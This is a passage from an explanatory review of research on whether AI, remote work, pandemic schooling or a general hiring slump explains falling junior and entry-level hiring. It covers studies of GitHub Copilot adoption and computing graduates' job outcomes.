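Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Their main difficulty was that occupations suited to remote work also tend to be more exposed to AI. The rank correlation between the two is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and software developers are near the top of both. The table shows how the junior share of new hires changed after 2022, in percentage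 points, for each standard deviation of remote-work suitability or AI exposure. They estimated each effect alone, then both together.

| Comparison | Remote work, alone | Remote work, with AI | AI, alone | AI, with remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By state and detailed occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| By firm and broad occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Remote work and AI each seem to explain the decline in junior hiring when analyzed separately. When they are analyzed together, more than four-fifths of remote work's estimated effect remains, while AI's shrinks by about 70%. The changes are modest in either case. By 2025, about one in 20 new hires for financial analyst jobs had shifted from junior to senior, compared with an occupation such as carpentry.

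Exposure to remote work is only a prediction, so Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. They matched these with firms whose mix of occupations was similarly exposed to both remote work and AI. From 2023 the junior share fell by about one percentage point more at the firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs.

One reason for caution is that when two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute the effect to the one that is measured better. The remote-work score is based on what employers offered in job advertisements, while the AI score is based on raters' guesses about a 2023 model. Lambert and Schindler found in simulations that random errors in the AI score would rarely produce their result, but the errors may not be random. If the raters misjudged coding or customer service in particular, the simulations would not show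 it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result from the ADP records. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. They also found slower growth in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler identify juniors by job titles and work histories from online profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. Nobody has yet shown whether this difference explains the disagreement.

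Remote work may also have led firms to adopt AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks and made routine office work machine-readable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite evidence that firms which adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. If remote work did lead to AI adoption, holding it constant would remove part of AI's own effect.

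Lambert and Schindler say that their results do not rule out a strong effect of AI, because the results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. If remote work is the main cause, firms can address it with better supervision and more days in the office.

### Schooling and the demand for graduates

People who left university between 2021 and 2025 had their schools closed or their classes moved online for part of their education. If they learned less, employers might have become reluctant to hire them for jobs that require a degree, which are also the jobs most exposed to AI.

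Of the checks Brynjolfsson and colleagues made on the gap between occupations, only the one for education changes the result substantially. The table shows how far employment growth for young workers in the most exposed quintile fell behind growth for those in the least exposed, with 95% margins of error. The first results column uses firms with records since 2018, and the second uses the larger group with records since 2021.

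| What the comparison holds constant | Firms since 2018, points | Firms since 2021, points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (±7.1) | −19.3 (±6.5) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (±8.0) | −17.4 (±7.4) |
| Remote work, Lambert and Schindler's measure | −15.2 (±9.0) | −18.5 (±9.2) |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (±10.4) | −5.9 (±14.7) |
| All three | −8.0 (±11.2) | −5.1 (±14.7) |

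With education held constant, the gap falls from 18 points to nine in the first group of firms, and the margin of error includes zero in both groups. The margins also widen because the data contain hardly any unexposed graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones. In the least exposed quintile, no occupation has more than 35% of workers with degrees.

Whether nine or 18 is the better estimate depends on why education matters. Something other than AI could have damaged the market for graduates, such as poor pandemic schooling or the growing number of computing graduates. Education would then be a confounder, a separate cause that happens to coincide with AI exposure. In that case the study should hold education constant, and the smaller estimate would be closer to AI's effect.

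Education would instead be the channel through which AI affects jobs if AI replaces the codified knowledge that degrees teach. AI would then hurt graduate jobs because they rely on that knowledge, and holding education constant would hide the damage. Even if AI caused the entire 18-point gap this way, the adjustment could reduce the estimate to zero. The adjustment would also do so if AI had no effect and all graduate jobs had weakened by 18 points for other reasons, so the regression cannot distinguish the two cases.

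Comparing jobs with similar education levels helps a little to separate the effect of AI from that of poor university education. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and the difference extended to workers up to age 30. Poor university education cannot explain this difference. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. Software development is in this second group, so the clearest evidence for an effect of AI comes from other kinds of work.

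Frank and colleagues tested the value of codified knowledge more directly. Using university syllabuses, they estimated how far each degree programme covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of programmes that covered more of these tasks found jobs slightly faster, and in highly exposed occupations they also earned slightly more than other graduates. They should have fared worse if AI had made such knowledge redundant. However, the pay advantage of entering an exposed occupation shrank by about 70%, as one would expect if AI were reducing demand. These results don't show what a computing degree taught today is worth, because students choose their programmes and the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier.

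### A general slump in hiring

Young people suffer most when firms stop recruiting, whatever the reason, because experienced workers can keep the jobs they have. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that ageing adds to the effect. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age, a year without hiring or dismissals shrinks the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, while every older group stays the same size because as many people age into it as leave.

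Rodgers and Kassens (2026), in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, argue that the American market has had little hiring and little firing since 2022. *Class of 2026* (2026), a series from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, adds that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs. EPI considers the low rate of hiring a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Iscenko and Curto Millet quote LinkedIn figures from July 2025 that put entry-level hiring 23% below its pre-pandemic level and all hiring 18% below, so most of the fall was common to all levels of experience.

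Meng and Chen report that young workers suffered comparable relative declines during and after the US recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. A drop in young people's share of exposed jobs therefore does not prove that AI is responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier declines began in recessions, while total employment has grown since 2022.

This explanation accounts for the difference between age groups better than for the difference between occupations. A uniform slump would have hit young people in all kinds of work, but in the ADP records their employment in the less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Hiring must have fallen further in exposed jobs for some other reason. Graduates start their careers later, which explains part of the difference, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that firms have cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs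 by more than that would produce.

Studies of job advertisements disagree on whether employers have cut back on beginners in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since 2022, and that junior ones had stabilised sooner. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whom Frank and colleagues cite, also found similar declines. Lambert and Schindler found a shift away from advertisements that ask for three years' experience or less, but the difference between occupations with low and high exposure was only about three percentage points. Advertisements thus give weaker support than payroll records to the idea that employers are replacing beginners.

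### Studies that find little or no effect

Several American studies have found no clear effect of AI on employment or unemployment in exposed occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale University, cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet, found no discernible break in overall employment trends after ChatGPT's release. Meng and Chen list three other studies with broadly similar results. Chandar, who also works on the ADP study, found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, in EIG's *AI and Jobs*, found small increases in exposed workers' unemployment on some measures of exposure, but said that these were not evidence that AI was the cause. Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment among exposed workers had barely changed. These results don't rule out a serious problem for beginners, who are too small a part of the workforce to change the totals much.

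Denmark allows a more direct test because researchers there know which workplaces use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both the tools and training, 93% of workers had used chatbots at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

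Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT's release, neither using a chatbot nor working for an employer that encouraged it had measurably changed earnings or hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. The result for software developers alone was also close to zero, although less precise.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but by as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did. If AI had been replacing beginners, employment should have fallen more where employers had adopted it. This is among the best evidence that something else caused much of the decline up to 2024.

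About 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to support their use, so chatbot use differed less between the two groups of workplaces than their policies suggest. If firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it, comparing the two groups would miss the effect. The data also end in December 2024, before the spread of coding agents, which can do much more of a junior developer's work than chatbots could. Raymond and Dillon, whose Copilot study is more directly about software work, did find less junior hiring at firms that adopted the tool.

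Results from other countries are mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, published in October 2026, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, though total headcount showed no discernible fall. This pattern resembles the one in ADP's records. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Hiring of young people had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which looks more like a general slump.

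### What the null results rule out

A study that finds no significant effect may have shown that the effect is small, or may have been too imprecise to detect it. Meng and Chen tried to find out which is true of the American studies by comparing those studies' margins of error with the largest effect that current AI use could plausibly have.

For that benchmark, they assumed that all the time workers save with AI turns into lost jobs. Surveys suggest that workers save about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI. If workers in an occupation use AI for 10% of their working hours, they would save 3.6% of those working hours, and the benchmark would be a fall in employment of roughly 3.6%.

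Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with data from the Current Population Survey. The largest fall within the margin of error was 0.39 per unit of AI time, or roughly 3.9% in the same occupation. This exceeds the benchmark of 0.36, the fall expected if every hour saved became lost work, so the data cannot exclude that possibility. The same was true of Chandar's comparison, where the upper limit was 0.45 and the benchmark 0.35. The results are also compatible with no job losses, so they provide no evidence of displacement. They do count against job losses twice as large as the time saved, which would be outside both limits.

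These limits depend on several assumptions:

- Employment responds in the same way to each hour of AI use in every occupation.
- Hours of AI use are proportional to an occupation's observed exposure score.
- The workers in the surveys of AI use resemble those in the employment data.
- The mix of occupations stays stable, and workers who lose exposed jobs do not move into less exposed ones, which would exaggerate the difference.
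- No other trend affects exposed and less exposed occupations differently.

Interest rates, remote work or another rival cause could make the last assumption false. The second assumption matters a lot because 0.39 and 0.36 are so close. If AI use rose with exposure about 10% more steeply than Meng and Chen assume, the Budget Lab comparison would narrowly exclude the benchmark. Their data for 22 broad occupational groups suggest that AI use rises much less steeply than they assume, in which case the null results would exclude even less. They also chose some details of the method after seeing the results, which makes such a narrow difference less reliable.

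The calculation covers workers of all ages. Meng and Chen did not convert the 19% shortfall among young workers to the same scale because they could not match the occupations and employment weights closely enough with the available data. A sharper test would require survey data on hours of AI use by occupation and, for beginners, by age as well.

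## What happened to hiring at firms that adopted coding tools

Payroll records and household surveys show which young workers fared worse, but not whether their employers were using AI. Several teams of economists have therefore tried to link individual firms' use of AI to their hiring. Most found that junior jobs declined at firms that used AI or were heavily exposed to it, but one team found more entry-level hiring at firms with GitHub Copilot. The findings differ partly because of the kinds of firms that choose to adopt AI. Raymond and Dillon's November 2026 study does the most to address this problem.

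### How adopters differed from other firms

GitHub began selling a version of Copilot for companies in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon matched GitHub's licence records with employment histories from Revelio Labs, which compiles them mainly from LinkedIn profiles. The data run from January 2021 to June 2025. The study covers 5,414 firms that already paid for GitHub's ordinary service, which does not use AI. These firms have 8,284 workers on average and together employ about 38% of the US programming workforce.

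The 3,368 firms that eventually adopted Copilot were already larger and growing faster than the other firms in September 2022. They averaged 10,754 workers, compared with 4,218 at the others, and their headcount had grown by 10.5% in a year, compared with 5.4%. Economists call this kind of pre-existing difference selection into adoption.

Raymond and Dillon compared firms that adopted coding tools with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Adopters' technical hiring, meaning recruitment of people who build, test, run or secure software, fell by about 10% relative to that of other firms, but their technical headcount rose by about 7%. Whether AI appears to reduce or increase employment therefore depends on which measure a study uses.

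Both results could appear even if AI had no effect. Suppose two firms each have 100 developers at the start of 2021 and lose ten a year. During a two-year boom, one hires 30 a year and the other ten, and afterwards both hire ten. The first firm's hiring has fallen by two-thirds, but it now has 140 developers, compared with an average of about 120 during the boom. The second firm's hiring and staff size haven't changed. If the first firm buys Copilot in 2023, a simple comparison of the two firms will make it look as if Copilot caused both the drop in hiring and the larger staff.

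### Contract reviews as an instrument

One way around this problem is to find an instrument, something that affects whether or when a firm adopts the tool but has no other effect on its hiring. Raymond and Dillon used routine contract reviews. Developers at a large company can't install Copilot until the legal, security and purchasing departments approve it. Those departments already meet GitHub's sales staff about once a year to review the existing contract, which is a convenient time to consider a new product. GitHub had scheduled these reviews before Copilot's launch, so their dates should have little to do with how a firm's hiring would otherwise have changed in 2023 and 2024.

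Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their first review after the launch with firms still waiting for theirs. The review made a firm 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot after six months, and 19.3 points more likely after twelve. Firms do not seem to have adjusted their purchases as the review approached. About 4% of firms without Copilot adopted it each month before the review, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review.

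For most firms, the review date did not affect whether they had Copilot a year later. In a hypothetical example, 50 of every 100 reviewed firms have it by then, compared with 30 of every 100 firms still waiting for a review. Of the 100 reviewed firms, 30 would have bought it anyway, 50 have not bought it, and 20 have it only because their review came early. Economists call those 20 compliers.

If the reviewed firms hire 7% fewer technical workers on average, and the review affects hiring only through Copilot, the whole reduction must come from the compliers. Their own hiring must have fallen by 7% / 0.20, or 35%. The general rule is:

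effect of Copilot on compliers = effect of the review on hiring / effect of the review on adoption

Raymond and Dillon do this calculation with logarithms, which changes the answer slightly. In their quarterly data, a review lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.073 after a year and raised adoption by 21.5 percentage points. Dividing −0.073 by 0.215 gives −0.34, which corresponds to a 29% fall in hiring.

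The method also assumes that a review never makes a firm adopt later than it otherwise would, which seems safe. More importantly, the result applies only to compliers, the firms that were willing to buy Copilot when it was convenient but not eager enough to arrange a separate purchase. Firms that rushed to buy it may have used it differently and changed their hiring by more or less.

### Fewer junior coders

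The table gives the results four quarters after a review, converted from logarithms to percentages. The middle column averages over all reviewed firms, and the last column scales that average up to estimate the effect on compliers.

| Outcome | All reviewed firms | Compliers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hiring | −7% | −29% (−61% to +9%) |
| Hiring of junior software engineers | −10% | −40% (−72% to +1%) |
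| Hiring of experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% (−56% to +64%) |
| Hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% (−22% to +122%) |
| Technical separations | +3% | +17% (−28% to +89%) |

A 29% fall would take an average firm from 55 technical hires a quarter before Copilot to 39. The intervals around both headline figures, 29% and 40%, are wide because the calculation combines the uncertainty of two estimates, and both include no effect. The review's direct effect on junior software hiring, before any scaling, is statistically significant. The evidence that Copilot reduced this hiring is therefore fairly good, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon put the two falls at 36% and 45%. The 36% came from monthly data, for which the November version gives 34%, so most of the drop from 36% to 29% comes from the switch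 to quarterly data.

The estimate for experienced engineers is too imprecise to show that they fared better than juniors. A comparison across eight technical roles is more convincing. It uses Raymond and Dillon's estimates of how much of each role is coding, based on job descriptions. After a review, junior hiring fell by about 7% more for each standard deviation increase in a role's coding share, while hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. The difference between the two groups is statistically clear.

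Junior hiring fell in the four most code-heavy roles (software engineer, application developer, data engineer and quality assurance engineer) and rose in the other four, although most of the individual estimates are imprecise. A general freeze on beginners would have reduced junior hiring in all eight roles, while experienced coders would also have been affected if demand for coders had fallen generally.

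Adopting Copilot could shift entry-level hiring away from code-heavy roles. At the end of 2022, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four code-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption lowers this share to 52%. They also estimate that juniors' share of all hires falls from 57% to 45% in those roles and rises from 54% to 68% in the other four. These estimates come without margins of error, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

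Raymond and Dillon suggest that coding is easier to separate from a junior's job than from an experienced engineer's, because a manager can specify a small piece of code, hand it over and check the result. Copilot could therefore save both groups time but reduce the need for new hires mainly at the junior level.

### Departures, headcount and experience

Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in separations, and so no sign of layoffs. Their results for all reviewed firms rule out an increase of more than roughly 12%, but the interval for compliers, the firms whose behaviour changed, includes increases of up to 89%.

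Total technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after a review, which is also statistically indistinguishable from no change. The fall in hiring would produce a drop of about this size. The average firm employs 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month. If it made 7.6% fewer hires, the monthly estimate at that point, it would be about 16 workers short after a year, or 2% of its technical staff. Scaling the 1.6% in the same way as the hiring results gives a reduction of about 8% at compliers. Their teams may well have shrunk, but the data are too imprecise to detect it.

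Technical job advertisements fell by about 14% after a review, though the estimate is only weakly significant. The time firms took to fill posts did not change measurably. This suggests that firms were opening fewer positions, not struggling to find people with AI skills. Raymond and Dillon also found no sign that firms had moved technical hiring to India, although these estimates are very imprecise.

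Firms seem to have become more demanding in hiring experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, these recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience, measured from their bachelor's degree. The share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Firms also hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of experienced positions they filled from their own staff did not clearly change. The education and experience of junior recruits stayed about the same.

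These changes are averages over all reviewed firms. If they came entirely from compliers, the average experience of the compliers' experienced recruits would have risen by six to eight years, which is hard to believe when the normal average is 8.7. LinkedIn profiles also lack a degree date for about half of the jobs in these data, so the shift towards experience is more credible than its estimated size.

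### Placebo tests

Contract reviews might coincide with something else that reduces hiring, such as annual budget cuts. Raymond and Dillon therefore ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where Copilot should not have had one. They first studied accountants, whose jobs are exposed to general AI tools and to cuts in office hiring but involve little programming. Accountant hiring did not fall after a review, which is evidence against the explanation that firms froze hiring company-wide or bought other AI products at the same meeting.

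As a placebo test, they also moved each firm's review date back by a year, to before Copilot's launch, and found no clear effect on technical hiring. This is limited evidence because the test follows firms for only two quarters after the false date, while the real decline appeared mainly in the third and fourth quarters. After two quarters, the placebo estimate for technical hiring was −3% and the real estimate was −5%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The result for junior software engineers is more reassuring because their placebo estimate was almost exactly zero.

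Firms with early reviews were similar to those with late reviews in hiring, recent growth and industry, but they were larger. GitHub's sales staff had tended to sign the biggest customers early in the calendar year, and each customer's subsequent reviews fell in the same months. Allowing for separate trends by firm size and industry hardly changed the estimates for total technical hiring. The gradual decline after a review also fits the slow introduction of a new tool better than a budget decision with immediate effect.

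### Copilot's share of the hiring slump

Technical hiring had begun to fall in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy Copilot. It also fell at firms that never bought it, where the monthly hiring rate across all jobs dropped from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimated how much of the overall decline Copilot could explain. Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at an average firm fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter, a loss of 16.1. Copilot's share depends on which firms the estimates apply to:

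- Applying the average effect of a review to every firm attributes 1.7 of the missing hires, or 10%, to Copilot.
- Applying the complier estimate only to the fraction of adopters who were compliers attributes about 3 hires, or 19%.
- Assuming that every adopter responded as compliers did attributes 8.1 hires, or 51%.

Raymond and Dillon conclude from the highest of these figures that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the decline. That is a reasonable reading, but they acknowledge that 51% is not a strict upper limit, because the firms that rushed to buy Copilot may have cut hiring more than compliers did. The part of the decline not attributed to Copilot includes the effects of higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom, and could also include the effects of other AI tools.

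The study covers large, established companies. Smaller firms might respond to cheaper programming by starting more projects and hiring more people. The data also end before coding agents came into wide use. Agents could replace more junior work, or some of the work of experienced engineers. But some of the lost jobs could return if firms cut hiring because they expected too much of Copilot.

Effects on individual firms may not add up to the effect on the whole economy. A graduate rejected by one company may find a similar job at a smaller employer, so the total loss of jobs would be smaller than the loss at that company. The total loss could also be larger if firms that adopt the tools win business from competitors, who then cut staff.

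Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond has a Microsoft Research fellowship. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though it's unclear which result would suit the company. Evidence that Copilot saves labour could attract both customers and bad publicity.

### Other ways to measure firms' use of AI

Few researchers can see which companies have bought an AI tool, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for job advertisements seeking a "GenAI integrator", someone to introduce or run generative AI in the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the roughly 280,000 US firms in their data had placed one. These were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

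Bouke Klein Teeselink used millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles to compare firms in Britain by how exposed their workforces were to AI (King's College London, 2025). Exposure does not measure whether a firm had bought or used AI.

Two other teams had data on purchases of coding tools. Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, used Copilot licences to identify adopters, then compared them with firms that looked otherwise similar. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, studied 17 million work tickets, the short descriptions that software teams use to assign and track tasks. They counted a firm as an adopter once it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, a competing tool.

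| Study | Firms | Measure of AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | 5,414, based in the Americas and Europe | Copilot licences, with review dates as the instrument | Junior software hiring down about 40% at compliers |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | About 280,000 in the US | Advertisements for AI integrators | Junior employment down about 9% after six quarters |
| King's College London | UK firms | Exposure of the workforce | Junior employment down 5.8% at highly exposed firms |
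| Baird and colleagues | About 26,000 | Copilot licences | Monthly chance of hiring an entry-level engineer up 6.6% |
| Chen and Stratton | 500 | Copilot or Cursor licences | Coding-type tasks up one percentage point as a share of work |

The 40% and 9% figures are closer than they look, because the first covers only new hires and the second covers everyone in junior jobs. If a firm normally replaces 30% of its junior staff each year and cuts that hiring by 30%, its junior workforce shrinks by 9% in a year. The studies also cover different jobs, since Hosseini and Lichtinger include juniors in every occupation.

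They too found that the decline came mainly from reduced hiring. Separations of juniors also fell at adopting firms, but by much less than hiring did. Employment of senior staff continued on its earlier trend. The loss of junior jobs was greater in occupations more exposed to AI, and largest among graduates of middle-ranking universities. Adopting firms also became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in advertisements for junior jobs, which is more direct evidence that they were changing what beginners do.

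Hosseini and Lichtinger address the objection that adopters are unusual firms in several ways. Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. The decline in junior employment remained when the researchers compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes any shock that affects both groups equally, and when they allowed for different trends in each industry. They also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms were especially sensitive to interest rates.

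These checks are useful, but they can't rule out a cause that affects only juniors at firms that adopted AI. For example, a company that had decided to rely on a smaller, more experienced staff might both hire an AI integrator and stop recruiting juniors. The timing is also a problem, because the junior decline began in the first quarter of 2023, before many of the firms that the study counts as adopters had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI, but they cannot test this directly. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which evidence about automation did not change employers' hiring plans, which makes this explanation less likely.

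Lining firms up by the date of each one's first advertisement for an integrator makes the results more persuasive. There was no clear difference in junior employment in the two years before the advertisement. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

The British study measures exposure, not adoption, so its 5.8% decline has the same weakness as the American comparisons of occupations. A Swedish study described by ProMarket, an economics publication, also compares employers by exposure. It found a large fall in hiring of workers aged 22 to 25, while separations changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish employers generally have to lay off the most recently hired staff first, which limits their choice of whom to dismiss, so both employment law and AI may have contributed to the pattern.

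### Why one study finds more entry-level hiring

Baird and colleagues found that firms with Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, with entry-level jobs driving the increase. They measured whether a firm hired at least one engineer in a month, so a company that cut its monthly intake from ten engineers to six would show no change. Raymond and Dillon found a reduction in a different measure, the number of hires at firms that continued to recruit. They found no clear effect on whether firms hired any technical workers in a month.

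That explains how Baird and colleagues could miss a decline, but not why they found an increase. The most likely reason is selection. Mar Carpanelli, who co-wrote the study, told Amor in an interview for *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills* that early adopters tend to be more technically mature and better resourced, which partly explains the increase in hiring. Raymond and Dillon's data show the same kind of difference, with adopters growing almost twice as fast as other firms before they could buy Copilot.

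Baird and colleagues tried to allow for this. Amor reports that they matched adopters with similar firms, and that a test using share prices gave no sign that adopters were simply in better financial health. Hiring also rose more where a larger share of staff used Copilot. But this doesn't show that Copilot caused the hiring, because a company with ambitious plans for its software would probably both recruit more engineers and buy more licences. The share-price test might not detect such plans, since a share price reflects the prospects of the whole business. Baird and colleagues work for LinkedIn and GitHub, both of which Microsoft owns, so their employers have much the same commercial interest as Dillon's.

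The choice of years may also matter. Baird and colleagues' data begin in 2018. Raymond and Dillon's main data begin in 2021, at the start of a hiring boom that was strongest at firms that later adopted Copilot. Hiring after 2022 looks weaker compared with the boom than with the years before it. Raymond and Dillon's instrument reduces this problem, because firms with early and late reviews went through the boom in similar ways.

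Raymond and Dillon's result is therefore stronger evidence of what Copilot does to junior hiring at large firms. The positive result could still be right for other employers. It covers nearly five times as many firms, some of which may expand when software becomes cheaper.

Chen and Stratton used work tickets to study engineers who were already employed, and did not report on hiring. Before firms adopted the tools, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were of the kind AI could help with most, such as tidying existing code or changing a user interface. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point. Engineers finished these tasks faster and then received slightly more of them, rather than moving on to planning or design. Chen and Stratton conclude that firms will still need people who can help with coding. But their results do not separate junior engineers from senior ones, so the extra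 coding could include work that firms would once have given to a new recruit.

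## Computing graduates' first jobs and the fall in enrolment

Some of the graduates firms turned away found other work that needs a degree, some work in shops and restaurants, and some are still looking. Firms' hiring records don't show these outcomes. In the United States, computing graduates now have one of the highest unemployment rates of graduates in any subject, but those with jobs are much more likely than other graduates to be using their degree. Fewer students have chosen computing since 2025.

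### Unemployment, underemployment and pay

Unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates is about 7.1%, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Philosophy, art history and ethnic studies graduates are all more likely to have a job.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York compares 73 majors using Census Bureau data on graduates aged 22 to 27. Skinner lists unemployment rates of 7.0% for computer science and 6.6% for physics in the 2024 figures, the latest by subject. According to VnExpress' *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, anthropology had the highest rate, at 7.9%, followed by computer engineering at 7.8%. The New York Fed reports a rate of 5.7% for all recent graduates in the first quarter of 2026.

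The ranking by underemployment is almost the opposite. Fewer than 20% of graduates in the two computing subjects had jobs that do not normally require a degree, compared with about 42% of all recent graduates and more than half of those in 17 majors. Of every 100 computer science graduates in the labour force, seven had no job and at most 19 were underemployed, which leaves at least 74 in graduate-level work. The same calculation for all recent graduates gives about 55.

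The Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* criticised the attention paid to an earlier edition of the unemployment figures, which put computer science at 6.1%. The rate has risen since then, which is a bad sign, but ranking subjects by unemployment alone makes computing look like a worse choice than it is. One possible reason is that computing graduates hold out for a job in their field, while anthropology graduates, who have fewer well-paid openings to wait for, take jobs in cafés.

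Computing graduates also still earn more than most others early in their careers, according to McClure's *Graduation Disruption* (2026), which matched the New York Fed's early-career pay figures to AI exposure scores. The advantage has tended to last. *College Majors and Earnings Growth* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that computer science and engineering graduates' earnings grow at least as fast as those of other graduates. An earlier study by Deming and Noray found that their earnings advantage shrinks over a career, but it compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. Neither study offers much evidence about careers that began after 2022.

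A preliminary analysis by the research firm Burning Glass, covering graduates up to the class of 2025, found that computing graduates' prospects had clearly worsened but were still better than those of graduates in most other subjects (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. The comparison has to be with other summers because the rate is always nearly two percentage points higher in those months, when new graduates start looking for work. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively searching, which adds almost two points to the rate. Their estimates combine all subjects, so they could miss a rise in unemployment confined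 to computing graduates.

### First jobs after the most exposed degrees

The best evidence on first jobs comes from tracking graduates into whatever work they find. For *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), Orr, Tucker and Warren used records that link degrees to later employment and earnings. These data include computing graduates who work in supermarkets, whom a study of software jobs would miss.

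They scored each major for AI exposure in three steps:

1. They used the American Community Survey to find out which occupations a major's graduates had typically entered.
2. They gave each occupation an exposure score based on its tasks, and averaged the scores by the share of graduates in each occupation. If 60% of a major's graduates entered an occupation that scores 0.8 and 40% entered one that scores 0.3, the major would score 0.6.
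3. They ranked the majors and divided them into ten groups, from least to most exposed, which stayed fixed throughout the study. A major therefore could not change groups because its graduates had started taking different jobs.

*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the most exposed subjects, and nursing and education among the least.

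After ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most exposed tenth of majors became five percentage points less likely to have any job in the quarter after graduation. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, which Orr and colleagues compare to the loss from graduating into a large recession. About half of this fall came from lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates, and the rest from a shift out of well-paid industries, such as information and professional services, into retail, restaurants and hotels.

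A fairly small shift between industries can have a large effect on average pay. Suppose 80 of every 100 graduates used to find professional jobs at $70,000 a year and the other 20 worked in shops at $30,000, for an average of $62,000. If ten of the 80 end up in shops instead, leaving 70 in professional jobs, the average falls to $58,000. If pay in both kinds of job is also 7% lower than it would have been, the average drops to about $54,000, a total fall of 13%.

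The gaps narrow as graduates spend longer in the labour market. Recent classes also change jobs more often, which suggests that some graduates take a poor first job and then move to a better one. But employment and earnings in the most exposed group do not fully recover during the period studied, which is short because the first class to graduate after ChatGPT's release finished in 2023. A study by the Strada Institute and Burning Glass, cited in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026), gives some reason for concern about the long run. It found that 52% of graduates were underemployed within a year of leaving university and 45% were still underemployed a decade later.

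It is less clear how much of the damage AI caused. Hill's *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (2026) reports that earnings in the most exposed group began to weaken before ChatGPT, and it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the slump in technology hiring. Frank and colleagues found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer exposed jobs. McClure notes that every major with a score more than one standard deviation above average had lost ground in employment. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but many of these majors also lead to technology companies, which were cutting recruitment anyway.

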